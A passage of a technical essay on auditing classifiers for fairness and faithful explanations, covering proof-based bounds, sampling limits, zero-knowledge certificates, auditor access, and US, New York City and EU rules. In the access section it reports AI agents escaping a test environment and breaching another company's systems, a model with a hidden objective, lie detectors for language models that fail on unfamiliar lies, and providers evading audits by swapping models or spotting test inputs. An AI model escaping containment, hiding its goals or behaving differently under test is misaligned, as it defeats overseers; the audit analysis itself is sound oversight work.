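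The "mean+diff" trick reduces this pessimism. Suppose the network's margin in favour of the right answer is f + g, and both parts depend on the same number y. When y is small, f is 0 and g averages 10, and when y is large, f is 10 and g averages 0. Other inputs move g by at most 1 in either direction. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives a bound of 0 − 1 = −1, which is too low to prove the answer right, because it combines a small y in f with a large y in g. If the proof instead moves g's average for each y into the first part, that part is always 10 and the remainder is at least −1, so the margin is at least 9. The trick works on parts that barely vary with some of their inputs, which the explanation identifies. In the table, it doubles the proven accuracy with the same amount of computation.

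When proofs were the same length, explanations that matched the network more closely gave tighter bounds. Proof length and bound tightness can therefore measure understanding, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using them to grade how simple and accurate any explanation of a network's mechanism is.

The main obstacle is the leftover error that no explanation covers. A hundred independent errors of 0.1 typically add up to about 1, because they mostly cancel, but without a proof that they cancel, the bound has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated several matrices separately. Each approximation was good, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

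They also had to write their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that learns a single set of features from which it reconstructs the activity of many layers at once. The proof moves through the network one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in each of ten layers, an early error can grow 1,024-fold. As a result, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model.

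Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, but the proof accounts for only the largest. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the largest feature averaged 30% of total feature activity at a neuron. Penalising the rest during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Gross and colleagues suggest a different remedy, estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case, which would give tighter bounds but no longer prove that they hold.

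## Auditing a provider who controls the model and the explanations

Proofs about a sufficient reason or a circuit rely on the network's weights, while sampling guarantees rely on the model's decisions. In an outside audit, the provider usually supplies both the weights and the decisions. A certificate's 5% error probability covers only the chance of a misleading sample. If the provider uses one model to answer the auditor and another to assess applicants, the certificate may be correct for the first model but doesn't apply to the second.

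The auditor therefore needs to know that the audited model is the one in use, that the provider had not seen the test cases when it settled on the model, and that the explanations describe this model.

### Checking explanations from decisions alone

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor who sees only the decisions and explanations that people receive. They treat an explanation as a region around a person and a simple rule that should match the model throughout that region. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it rejects everyone who earns between $30,000 and $35,000 and has missed at least two payments. The region contains everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "reject". Explanations from Anchors have this form, and so, implicitly, do those from LIME, a popular method that fits a linear rule to the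 model's behaviour near one input. Shapley values don't, because they specify no region.

Write f for the model, g for the rule and R for the region. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

local loss = Pr(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R).

The auditor chooses a limit γ and estimates the explainability loss, the share of people whose explanation has a local loss of γ or more. If γ is 10% and the explainability loss is 3%, then 3% of people received an explanation that is wrong for at least 10% of the people it covers.

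The auditor has a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation for each. To test the lender's explanation, the auditor looks for other people in the sample who fit the description. Estimating the local loss to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes 738 such people by Hoeffding's inequality. If 1% of applicants fit the description, the sample must contain about 73,800 applicants. If only one in a million fits, the sample must contain about 738 million.

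The auditor could try to pool rough estimates from many regions, but this doesn't help in the worst case. Let λ be the smallest share of the population in any region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing method there is a model and a set of explanations for which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless the sample is larger than

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

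Here c₀ and c₁ are constants and ε is the larger of the auditor's two tolerances, ε₁ for the limit γ and ε₂ for the explainability loss. The proof constructs models for which a handful of cases from a region give the auditor no information about which model the provider is using.

They also give a method whose estimate is accurate with high probability, for any model and set of explanations, given a sample of about

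1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. It splits the sample in two and uses the second half to test the explanations given to the first. With γ = 10%, ε₁ = 10% and λ = 1%, the second term is a million. Both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ, so the size of the regions largely determines whether an audit is feasible.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the population lies on three concentric spheres of nearly equal radius in d dimensions, with a third on each. The model accepts people on the inner and outer spheres and rejects those on the middle one. For any explanation of a decision on the outer sphere that consists of a ball and a linear rule, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population. In 20 dimensions, that is one person in 1.16 billion,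 so the auditor would need over a billion random cases to expect one inside the ball. The proven minimum number of cases is lower because c₀ is small.

The example is artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of image classifiers are similarly specific to one image. They think Anchors can be auditable for tabular data with few features. Even then, a low loss doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because a region that contains only the applicant has zero loss but explains nothing.

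A later paper, *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026), supports their conclusion and clarifies when small regions matter. It studies how many cases are needed to estimate the average decision in each person's region. For a rule like "reject", that average gives the local loss directly. The sample size depends on α, the largest number of people who can be chosen so that none falls in another's region. If everyone's region is the whole population, α is 1 and a small sample is enough, however complex the model. Many small, separate regions make α large, and the sample may then have to be large too. The paper also proves that at most a fraction 2λα of the population can have regions that each hold a fraction λ or less of the population. For example, if α is 100, at most 2% of people can have regions that each hold 0.01% of the population or less.

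### Access that avoids the bound

The lower bound applies only to auditors who see random cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that more access to the model could help, but don't specify what kind. Permission to submit invented cases helps, because the auditor can use a population model to generate 738 people inside the region and ask for the decision on each. The number of queries then doesn't depend on how many real people the region contains. An auditor with the weights can run these cases without the provider's help, or try to prove that the rule holds throughout the region.

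An auditor with either kind of access still needs to know the population. Bressan and colleagues prove that estimating the averages can be impossible even for someone who knows the model exactly, because the averages depend on who is in each region. If invented cases look unlike real applications, the provider can also recognise them and answer them differently.

### Explanations that make an audit cheaper

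An honest provider's explanations can save the auditor a lot of work. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, consider an auditor who wants to know whether a feature such as postcode ever affects a model's decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If postcode changes the decision in at least 1% of pairs, an auditor who submits 299 pairs has at least a 95% chance of finding one where it does, because the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

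Suppose the provider gives a counterfactual explanation with each decision, which is the closest application that would get the opposite decision. If the model is linear, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. The counterfactual then differs from the original application in each feature in proportion to that feature's weight. If the weights are 2 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for postcode, a rejected applicant's counterfactual has two units more income for every unit less debt, and the same postcode. One explanation is therefore enough to show whether postcode has any weight.

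Other explanations help less. In the worst case, Anchors give the auditor no information beyond the decisions, although typical Anchors saved many queries in experiments. For a decision tree, where the explanation is the path that led to the decision, the auditor may need as many queries as the tree has nodes.

Yadav and colleagues assume for these results that the provider is truthful. A provider that always left postcode out of its counterfactuals would pass the one-query audit. The auditor could submit the counterfactual and confirm that the decision changes, but this wouldn't rule out a closer application with the same effect.

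### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can replace some of this trust without revealing the model. To make a commitment, the provider publishes a short string computed from the model's weights and a random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the provider can't feasibly find a different model that matches it.

A zero-knowledge proof then lets the provider prove a statement about the committed model, such as "this model rejects this application", without revealing anything else about the weights. An honest provider can always convince the auditor, and the proof is probabilistically sound because a dishonest provider has only a negligible probability of convincing the auditor of a false statement.

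These proofs take a lot of computation because the provider has to express the original computation as arithmetic on whole numbers and prove that every step is correct. Designers therefore look for results that are easier to check than to find. For example, factoring 3,127 takes some work, but one multiplication confirms that 53 and 59 are its factors. Similarly, a provider can compute a fairness certificate outside the proof and prove only that the result is correct.

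### What existing systems certify

Some systems, such as *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), issue a certificate for one person. *FairProof* certifies a radius around the applicant's unprotected features, within which everyone gets the same decision, whatever their protected attributes. To find the radius, the provider sets the protected attributes to each possible combination and calculates how far the other features must move before the decision changes. If the distance is 0.3 with sex recorded as female and 0.2 with it recorded as male, the radius is 0.2. If changing the recorded sex alone changes the decision, the radius is zero. The system reports a lower bound on each distance, because the exact distance would take much longer to prove.

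*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves similar statements about much larger networks. Their system, PANDA, encloses each neuron's response between two straight lines and uses the lines to bound the network's output. For common S-shaped responses, the provider has to check only four points to prove that a line stays on the right side of the curve over the whole interval. The large networks in their tests recognise handwritten digits, and they tested the fairness version on only one network, which had ten hidden neurons. Their timings leave out the zero-knowledge part of the proofs, which they expect to increase the time by a small constant factor.

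*ExpProof* (2025) applies the same approach to explanations. The provider proves that it ran a version of LIME correctly on the confidential model, and checking the proof takes 0.12 seconds. This prevents the provider from inventing an explanation, but the linear rule LIME produces can still be wrong for many people in the region it covers, even when it is computed correctly.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) certifies the group fairness gap among the clients a provider has served. After each decision, the client sends the auditor a string that commits to the application and the decision. Later, the provider proves that the gap across all its records is within the tolerance. It also proves, for ν randomly chosen clients in each group, that the record matches the client's string and that the committed model made the decision.

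To change the measured gap by ε, a dishonest provider has to change at least one group's selection rate by ε/2, so at least that share of the group's records must be false. The random checks therefore catch it with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

A provider that hides one percentage point of the gap has about a five-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection with 3,800 checks per group, and a 0.7% chance with 1,000. (The formula doesn't support the one sentence in the paper that gives the smaller figure for 1,000 checks.) The guarantee assumes that the clients are real and that nobody colludes.

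Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, use no test cases at all. They bound the gap between two groups from the weights and a few published figures about each group. For logistic regression, a linear model whose total is converted into a score between 0 and 1, the bound is

gap ≤ ¼ × |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + ½ × Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i, δᵢ is the difference between the groups' averages for that feature, and Δᵢ is the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average.

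The second term can make the bound useless. Suppose a model has ten features, each with a weight of 0.5, and people differ from their group's average by up to 0.5 on each. The second term is then 1.25, or 125 points, even if the two groups are identical. Zhang and colleagues report that the bound is closely correlated with the measured fairness of their models, so it may still be useful for comparing models. The bound also concerns average scores, which can be equal even when selection rates differ.

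| System | What the certificate covers | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One person | Network with about 130 parameters at most | 1.2 minutes on German credit data |
| PANDA | One input | Network with 2.9 million parameters | 4 to 6 minutes |
| ExpProof | One explanation | Fully connected network | At most 1.5 minutes |
| OATH | All clients served so far | Logistic regression | 83 to 85 minutes per audit |
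| FairZK | Any population with the stated group figures | Network with 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes |

The systems ran on different computers, so only large differences in time matter. OATH also becomes much slower with larger models. Franzese and colleagues estimate that an existing method needs around nine minutes to prove one decision by a large image classifier. At that rate, 7,600 checks in sequence would take about 47 days. For language models, Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one output of a model with 13 billion parameters. By Hoeffding's inequality, comparing two groups' selection rates to within 5 points requires 2,952 decisions, which would take about a month to prove at that speed.

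### Fix the model first, then draw the test data

A valid cryptographic proof can still be misleading if the provider already knew the audit data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass on such data and fail on fresh data from the same population. Six of the nine certification schemes in the paper's survey were at least partly exposed to this problem. FairProof and OATH were not among the six, but their guarantees cover only the applications they check, not the wider population.

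The remedy is to do things in the right order:

1. The provider commits to a model.
2. The auditor draws new cases at random from the population, independently of the model and its training data.
3. The provider proves that the committed model meets the requirement on those cases.
4. The auditor never uses those cases again.

The order matters because Hoeffding's inequality requires the auditor to draw the cases independently of the model. If the provider sees the cases before it commits, the model can depend on them, and a good result on the sample may not hold for the population.

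Luck and colleagues work out the guarantee for accuracy. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate. The auditor passes the model if its error rate on n fresh cases is at most t + δ. The probability of failing a model whose true error rate is at most t, and the probability of passing one whose true error rate is above t + 2δ, are then each at most

2 exp(−2nδ²).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 2 points, this probability is 0.07%. If t is 10%, the auditor passes models with an observed error rate of up to 12%, and can be confident that their true error rate is at most 14%. Reducing δ to 1 point at the same probability requires 40,000 cases. The same method works for demographic parity, but measuring a difference between two groups takes more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 2-point margin with the same error probability requires 20,000 people in each group.

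A provider that fails can commit to another model and try again, and each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If an unacceptable model has a 0.07% chance of passing each attempt, the chance that at least one passes could reach almost 5% after 70 attempts. The auditor should therefore draw new cases for each attempt, and either limit the number of attempts or allow for them when choosing the sample size.

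Fresh data can be slow to collect, especially for audits of equal opportunity in lending, where it can take years to learn who repaid. Luck and colleagues describe three ways to maintain a supply of unseen cases but leave open which is best. The auditor can gather new data regularly, use further cryptography to hide the test data during the audit, or audit continuously on users' own queries.

Their remedy doesn't cover properties of the training process, such as whether it protected people's privacy, because the auditor can't test those on fresh cases. The auditor also has to confirm that the provider uses the committed model after the audit. The provider can prove that each decision came from that model as it makes the decision, or the auditor can check a random sample later, as in OATH.

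### What each level of access supports

Auditors often get little access even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

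The value of more access depends on the claim being audited. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups, then trained other networks to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. With networks of at least moderate size, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 points, while seeing the classifier's scores and internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This is plausible because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs.

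Access mattered more for detecting false answers. In a second experiment, the provider sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured how often a detector rated a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. With access only to decisions, it did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing. On average, access to logits added 8 points, the last hidden layer another 6 and the first hidden layer another 5, bringing the rate to about 69%. By comparison, a zero-knowledge proof of each answer would expose almost every false one.

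Detectors can also fail in situations that differ from their training. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by language models. The same measure averaged 99% for the kind of lie in the training data but 67% for other kinds, even with full access.

| Access | Claims it can support | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on random real cases | Gaps between groups | Few cases fall inside an explanation's region |
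| Decisions on invented cases | Whether an explanation holds in its region, and whether changing one attribute changes the decision | The provider may recognise the tests |
| Scores or logits | Shifts too small to change a decision | Equal average scores can hide unequal selection rates |
| Weights | Proofs for every input in a region, and claims about circuits | The provider may use a different model |
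| Training data | Whether the test cases were new, and how the records define the outcome | The model may come from other data |

The first four rows are cumulative, since an auditor with the weights can calculate every score and decision. Training data are a separate kind of evidence, most useful alongside the weights. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. To confirm that a model came from the data provided, an auditor can retrain it or ask for a cryptographic proof of training. Even then, the auditor would have to test how the model treats new applicants.

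## What laws and standards require, and how much assurance is enough

An auditor can show only what their access allows. Laws and technical standards specify what evidence is required, but most of them omit at least one part of a partial guarantee, usually the error probability.

### The four-fifths rule and significance tests in court

In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages one group without good reason, whatever the employer intended. The usual first check is the 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Several federal agencies adopted the guidelines, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination.

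Under the guidelines as they stood in EEOC (2024), agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. The guidelines therefore set a tolerance for the ratio, with exceptions, but no significance level or sample size.

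The agencies usually look at the whole hiring process first, and examine its individual steps only if the overall result shows adverse impact. Suppose a model passes 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.70, and interviewers then hire 20% of the men and 28% of the women who passed. The employer hires 10% of men and 9.8% of women overall, so the agencies would normally not examine the model. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot defend a test that screens out one group by pointing to a good overall result.

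Courts often rely on significance tests. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court treated a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" as suspicious. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 4.6% and three to about 0.3%, so the p-value cutoff is about 17 times lower at three than at two.

The ratio and the significance test can lead to opposite results in court, as they can in an audit. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a case in which more than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white officers had passed a drug test. The ratio of the pass rates was close to 1, but the difference was statistically significant, and the court accepted that difference as initial evidence of disparate impact. The police department could still defend the test as necessary for the job.

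### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order makes it difficult for the EEOC to act against hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally.

The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when it announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) presumes that employment practices are job-related. It would require plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. It also says that the EEOC's rules on validation studies, which employers use to show that a test predicts job performance, are unlawful.

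The National Women's Law Center (2026) calls the opinion factually and legally wrong, and argues that only Congress and the courts can change the law. The employment law firm Littler notes that disparate-impact claims remain available under federal and state law, so applicants or a state could still sue an employer that stops testing for disparities, and win. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing.

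Federal agencies have also begun to withdraw the guidelines themselves. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to them from its rules on July 31, 2026. According to the National Law Review that month, the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. The EEOC said the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

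If courts adopt the opinion's test, a measured gap will no longer be enough. A plaintiff would have to compare the employer's model with an alternative on the same applicants, and someone would have to set a tolerance for "equally effective". Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 14,979 applicants with known job performance for estimating the difference in the two models' accuracy to within 2 percentage points, with a 5% error probability in one direction. The normal approximation gives only 677 if exactly one of the models is right on 10% of applicants. Few plaintiffs have performance records for even 677 people, because employers hold the records and have none for the applicants they rejected.

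### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring and promotion tools. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the calculations. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, the auditor computes a selection rate and divides it by the highest rate in that set of categories to get the impact ratio. The employer must publish the ratios, the rates, the number of applicants in each category and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

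The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the audit requirement, although the figure might help a plaintiff. The rule doesn't require confidence intervals or significance tests either, though its own worked example shows why they matter. The p-values here come from a two-sided z-test.

| Comparison in the city's example | Selected | Impact ratio | p-value |
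|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 555 of 1,181 and 667 of 1,390 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Black and White applicants | 170 of 390 and 412 of 797 | 0.84 | 0.9% |
| Native American women and White men | 7 of 17 and 215 of 412 | 0.79 | 37% |

Only the last ratio is below 0.8, and selecting one more Native American woman would have raised it to 0.90. The evidence of a disparity is much stronger for Black applicants, whose ratio is above 0.8. Even that evidence is not conclusive, because a Bonferroni correction for comparing six racial categories with the one that has the highest rate raises the p-value to 5.2%.

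The auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which would exclude the Native American women. The threshold should be a count rather than a share, because the precision of a category's rate depends on how many people are in it. In the city's second example, with 168 applicants, a category of four people makes up 2.4% and must be included. The tool scored three of the four above the median, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that rate is 19% to 99%. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,999 people, even though Hoeffding's inequality would give its selection rate to within about 3 points.

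For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers interview half of their applicants, however. Suppose two groups are equally large and 50% of each score above the median, but 15% of the first group and 5% of the second are in the top tenth. The impact ratio would be 1.00, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth would select the second group at a third of the first group's rate.

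Audits normally have to use historical data from real applicants. They may use "test data" instead if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", which the rule does not define. Significance is a property of a result, so an audit of a perfectly fair tool would usually find no significant difference, however many applicants it covered. A workable rule would specify the largest acceptable margin of error for each rate.

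### What employers published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), had found only 13 reports. These small numbers don't prove that employers broke the law because, as *Null Compliance* pointed out, employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools.

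In that earlier study, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio independently has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 30 ratios has a 71% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

Some audits revealed nothing about the tool. One used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible because the rule divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

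Missing demographic data was a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far it could change each ratio. If a tool selected s of a group's a known applicants, and x more applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

s/(a + x) to (s + x)/(a + x).

The city's example leaves out 250 people. Under the extreme assumption that all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be between 170/640 and 420/640, and the impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27. If the 250 had the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio would be between 0.77 and 0.94. In the published audits that reported missing data, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second.

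Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's enforcement agency had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division.

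The federal retreat may also affect the city's law, which takes its racial and sex categories from the EEO-1 report that large employers file with the EEOC. The EEOC has proposed abolishing that report. Littler notes that Colorado avoided this problem by tying its reporting law to the EEO-1 format of March 1, 2026.

### European law and technical standards

The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk. Their providers must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The instructions for use must give the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. People significantly affected by a high-risk system's decision can ask for a clear explanation of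 the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The EU AI Act comes closer than New York's Local Law 144 to requiring a partial guarantee, because providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", while the New York law requires no threshold. But providers choose the metrics and thresholds, and those that make hiring tools can usually assess their own compliance, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

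European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18283, a standard on managing bias, to help providers meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Once the EU formally cites such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the duties it covers. A draft does not create this presumption, and its contents can still change.

International standards describe methods in more detail. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) describes ways to treat unwanted bias at each stage of developing a classification or regression model. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, such as solvers and calculated output bounds, to prove that a neural network is robust within a region of inputs.

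Voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Special Publication 1270 (2022), divides bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds, and warns that treating only the statistical kind leaves the others in place. A 2026 NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger set of questions the benchmark represents. Accuracy on the larger set needs a wider uncertainty interval, for the same reason that a verdict about all future applicants is less certain than one about an audit pool.

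| Source | Tolerance | Error probability | Sample size | Form of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines | Ratio of 0.8, with exceptions | None | None | Records by sex and race |
| US courts | None | Two or three standard deviations | None | None |
| Local Law 144 | None | None | None | Published summary with counts |
| EU AI Act | Provider chooses | Provider chooses | "Sufficiently representative" | Technical file and instructions |
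| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | User chooses | None | None | Records of the bias treatment |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | User chooses | Not needed for a proof | Not needed for a proof | Description of the property and method |
| NIST guidance | None | User chooses | None | Recommendations only |

The only fixed numbers in the table date from the 1970s. Four-fifths is a convention, like the proposed overlap of 0.8 for a stable circuit, and nobody derived it by weighing the harm of a wrong approval against that of a wrong rejection. One reason to leave the numbers open is that a wrong rejection does more harm in some settings than in others. But a provider who chooses them privately can do so after seeing the results. A regulator could prevent this by requiring providers to register the metric, tolerance and error probability before testing, which would make the EU's "prior defined" requirement enforceable.

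### Good results and the right to reasons

An audit can show that a model's decisions are acceptable without showing how the model reaches them. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that, for scientific simulations, this kind of evidence can be enough to justify trust. Their view, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing a computer's result if the process behind it reliably produces trustworthy results, even if nobody can follow every step. They named four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

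People already treat many drugs and instruments this way. The approach fits the evidence in this field well because sampling and proofs are forms of verification, and certificates for a changed population are a kind of robustness analysis. It also does not depend on explanations that may be unfaithful.

One difficulty is deciding whose results to include in a model's track record. A hiring model that is right for 95% of applicants overall could be right for only 50% of a group that makes up 5% of applicants, and 97.4% of the rest. A member of that group has little reason to trust it. The record also leaves out the people the employer rejected, so a model could wrongly reject thousands of good applicants without those errors appearing in it.

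A deeper objection is that evidence of reliability may satisfy a regulator but doesn't tell applicants why they were rejected. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has argued that people need explanations to advocate for themselves, by correcting mistakes, contesting unfair rules or changing what they do. If a model rejects an applicant because of a wrong employment date, knowing that the model is right 95% of the time doesn't help the applicant correct the error. In later work on medical AI, Durán and Karin Jongsma accept that trusting an algorithm's result doesn't settle what a doctor ought to do with it.

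The objection is convincing for decisions about individuals, but it doesn't require a model that people can understand completely. A contrastive reason, which states a change to the application that would have changed the decision, is often enough, and the auditor can check it by running the model once on the altered application. The regulator needs a good record, and each rejected applicant should also get a checked reason. A false reason would be worse than none, since an applicant might spend two years gaining experience that makes no difference.

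### An assurance case for the screening model

An assurance case organizes these different kinds of evidence into an argument. It breaks a main claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each and records the remaining doubts. Engineers developed assurance cases for dangerous systems. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people.

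In this example, an employer uses a model to screen job applicants. The top claim is that during 2027 the model will treat the employer's male and female applicants alike, within stated tolerances, and give rejected applicants true reasons. Each piece of evidence in the table has a 5% error probability.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates differ by less than 5 points | Equivalence test on 3,300 recent applicants of each sex | Next year's applicants may differ |
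| Selection rates among the qualified differ by less than 5 points | The same test on 3,300 of each sex whom experts judged qualified | The experts may be biased too |
| Changing only the recorded sex changes at most 1% of decisions | No change in 299 random applications | Other features may stand in for sex |
| At least 95% of rejected applicants get a reason that would have reversed the decision | The stated change reversed all 59 random rejections tested | Applicants may be unable to make the change |
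| At least 99% of decisions in use come from the audited model | 299 random decisions all match the committed model | The provider may have left decisions out of the log |

The third column is as important as the second. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. For a hiring model, someone who doesn't work for the provider should write the doubts, and the provider should answer each one with evidence or leave it open in the published case.

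The case also needs an argument that the five sub-claims are enough to establish the top claim. Here they aren't quite enough, because the top claim covers all of 2027 and the evidence comes from earlier applicants. The employer can address this by monitoring decisions through the year or by narrowing the claim.

### Dividing the error budget

Suppose the auditor is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5 × 5% = 25%. If the sub-claims fail independently, it is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%. It could be as low as 5% if all five would fail together, as they might if the provider had falsified its records.

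To be 95% sure of all five results in the worst case, the auditor has to keep the tests' error probabilities to a total of 5%, for example 1% each. Reducing each from 5% to 1% raises the sample for each equivalence test from about 3,300 to 5,400 per group, the number of cases from 299 to 459, and the number of rejections from 59 to 90.

Splitting the error budget equally isn't always cheapest. When the number of cases grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, as in Hoeffding's inequality, the cheapest split gives each sub-claim a share proportional to how fast its cost grows with that logarithm. If evidence for one sub-claim costs six times as much as for each of the other four, a 5% budget should be split into 3% for that sub-claim and 0.5% for each of the others. This saves only about 7%, so equal shares are usually good enough.

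Some doubts don't shrink with more data. Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% sure, and there is a 4% chance that next year's applicants will differ enough to matter. That leaves a 1% chance of error for all the sampling combined, or 0.2% for each of five sub-claims. This is still feasible, because by Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a gap to within 5 points takes 2,764 people per group at a 0.2% chance of error, compared with 2,120 at 1%. But if the chance that applicants will differ is 6%, no amount of sampling can make the auditor 95% sure.

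The calculation is different for the error probability of the final verdict. Suppose the auditor passes the model only if it passes all five tests. If the top claim is false because a sub-claim is false, the model can pass only if the test of that sub-claim makes a mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The auditor therefore passes a bad model at most 5% of the time, even without correcting for multiple tests. A regulator deciding how far to trust a particular model that has passed still needs the first calculation.

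### What a usable certificate contains

A certificate needs eight entries before a reader can rely on it. The next table gives possible entries for one sub-claim about the screening model and compares them with the example the city published to show employers what a compliant bias audit looks like.

| Entry | Screening model | The city's example |
|---|---|---|
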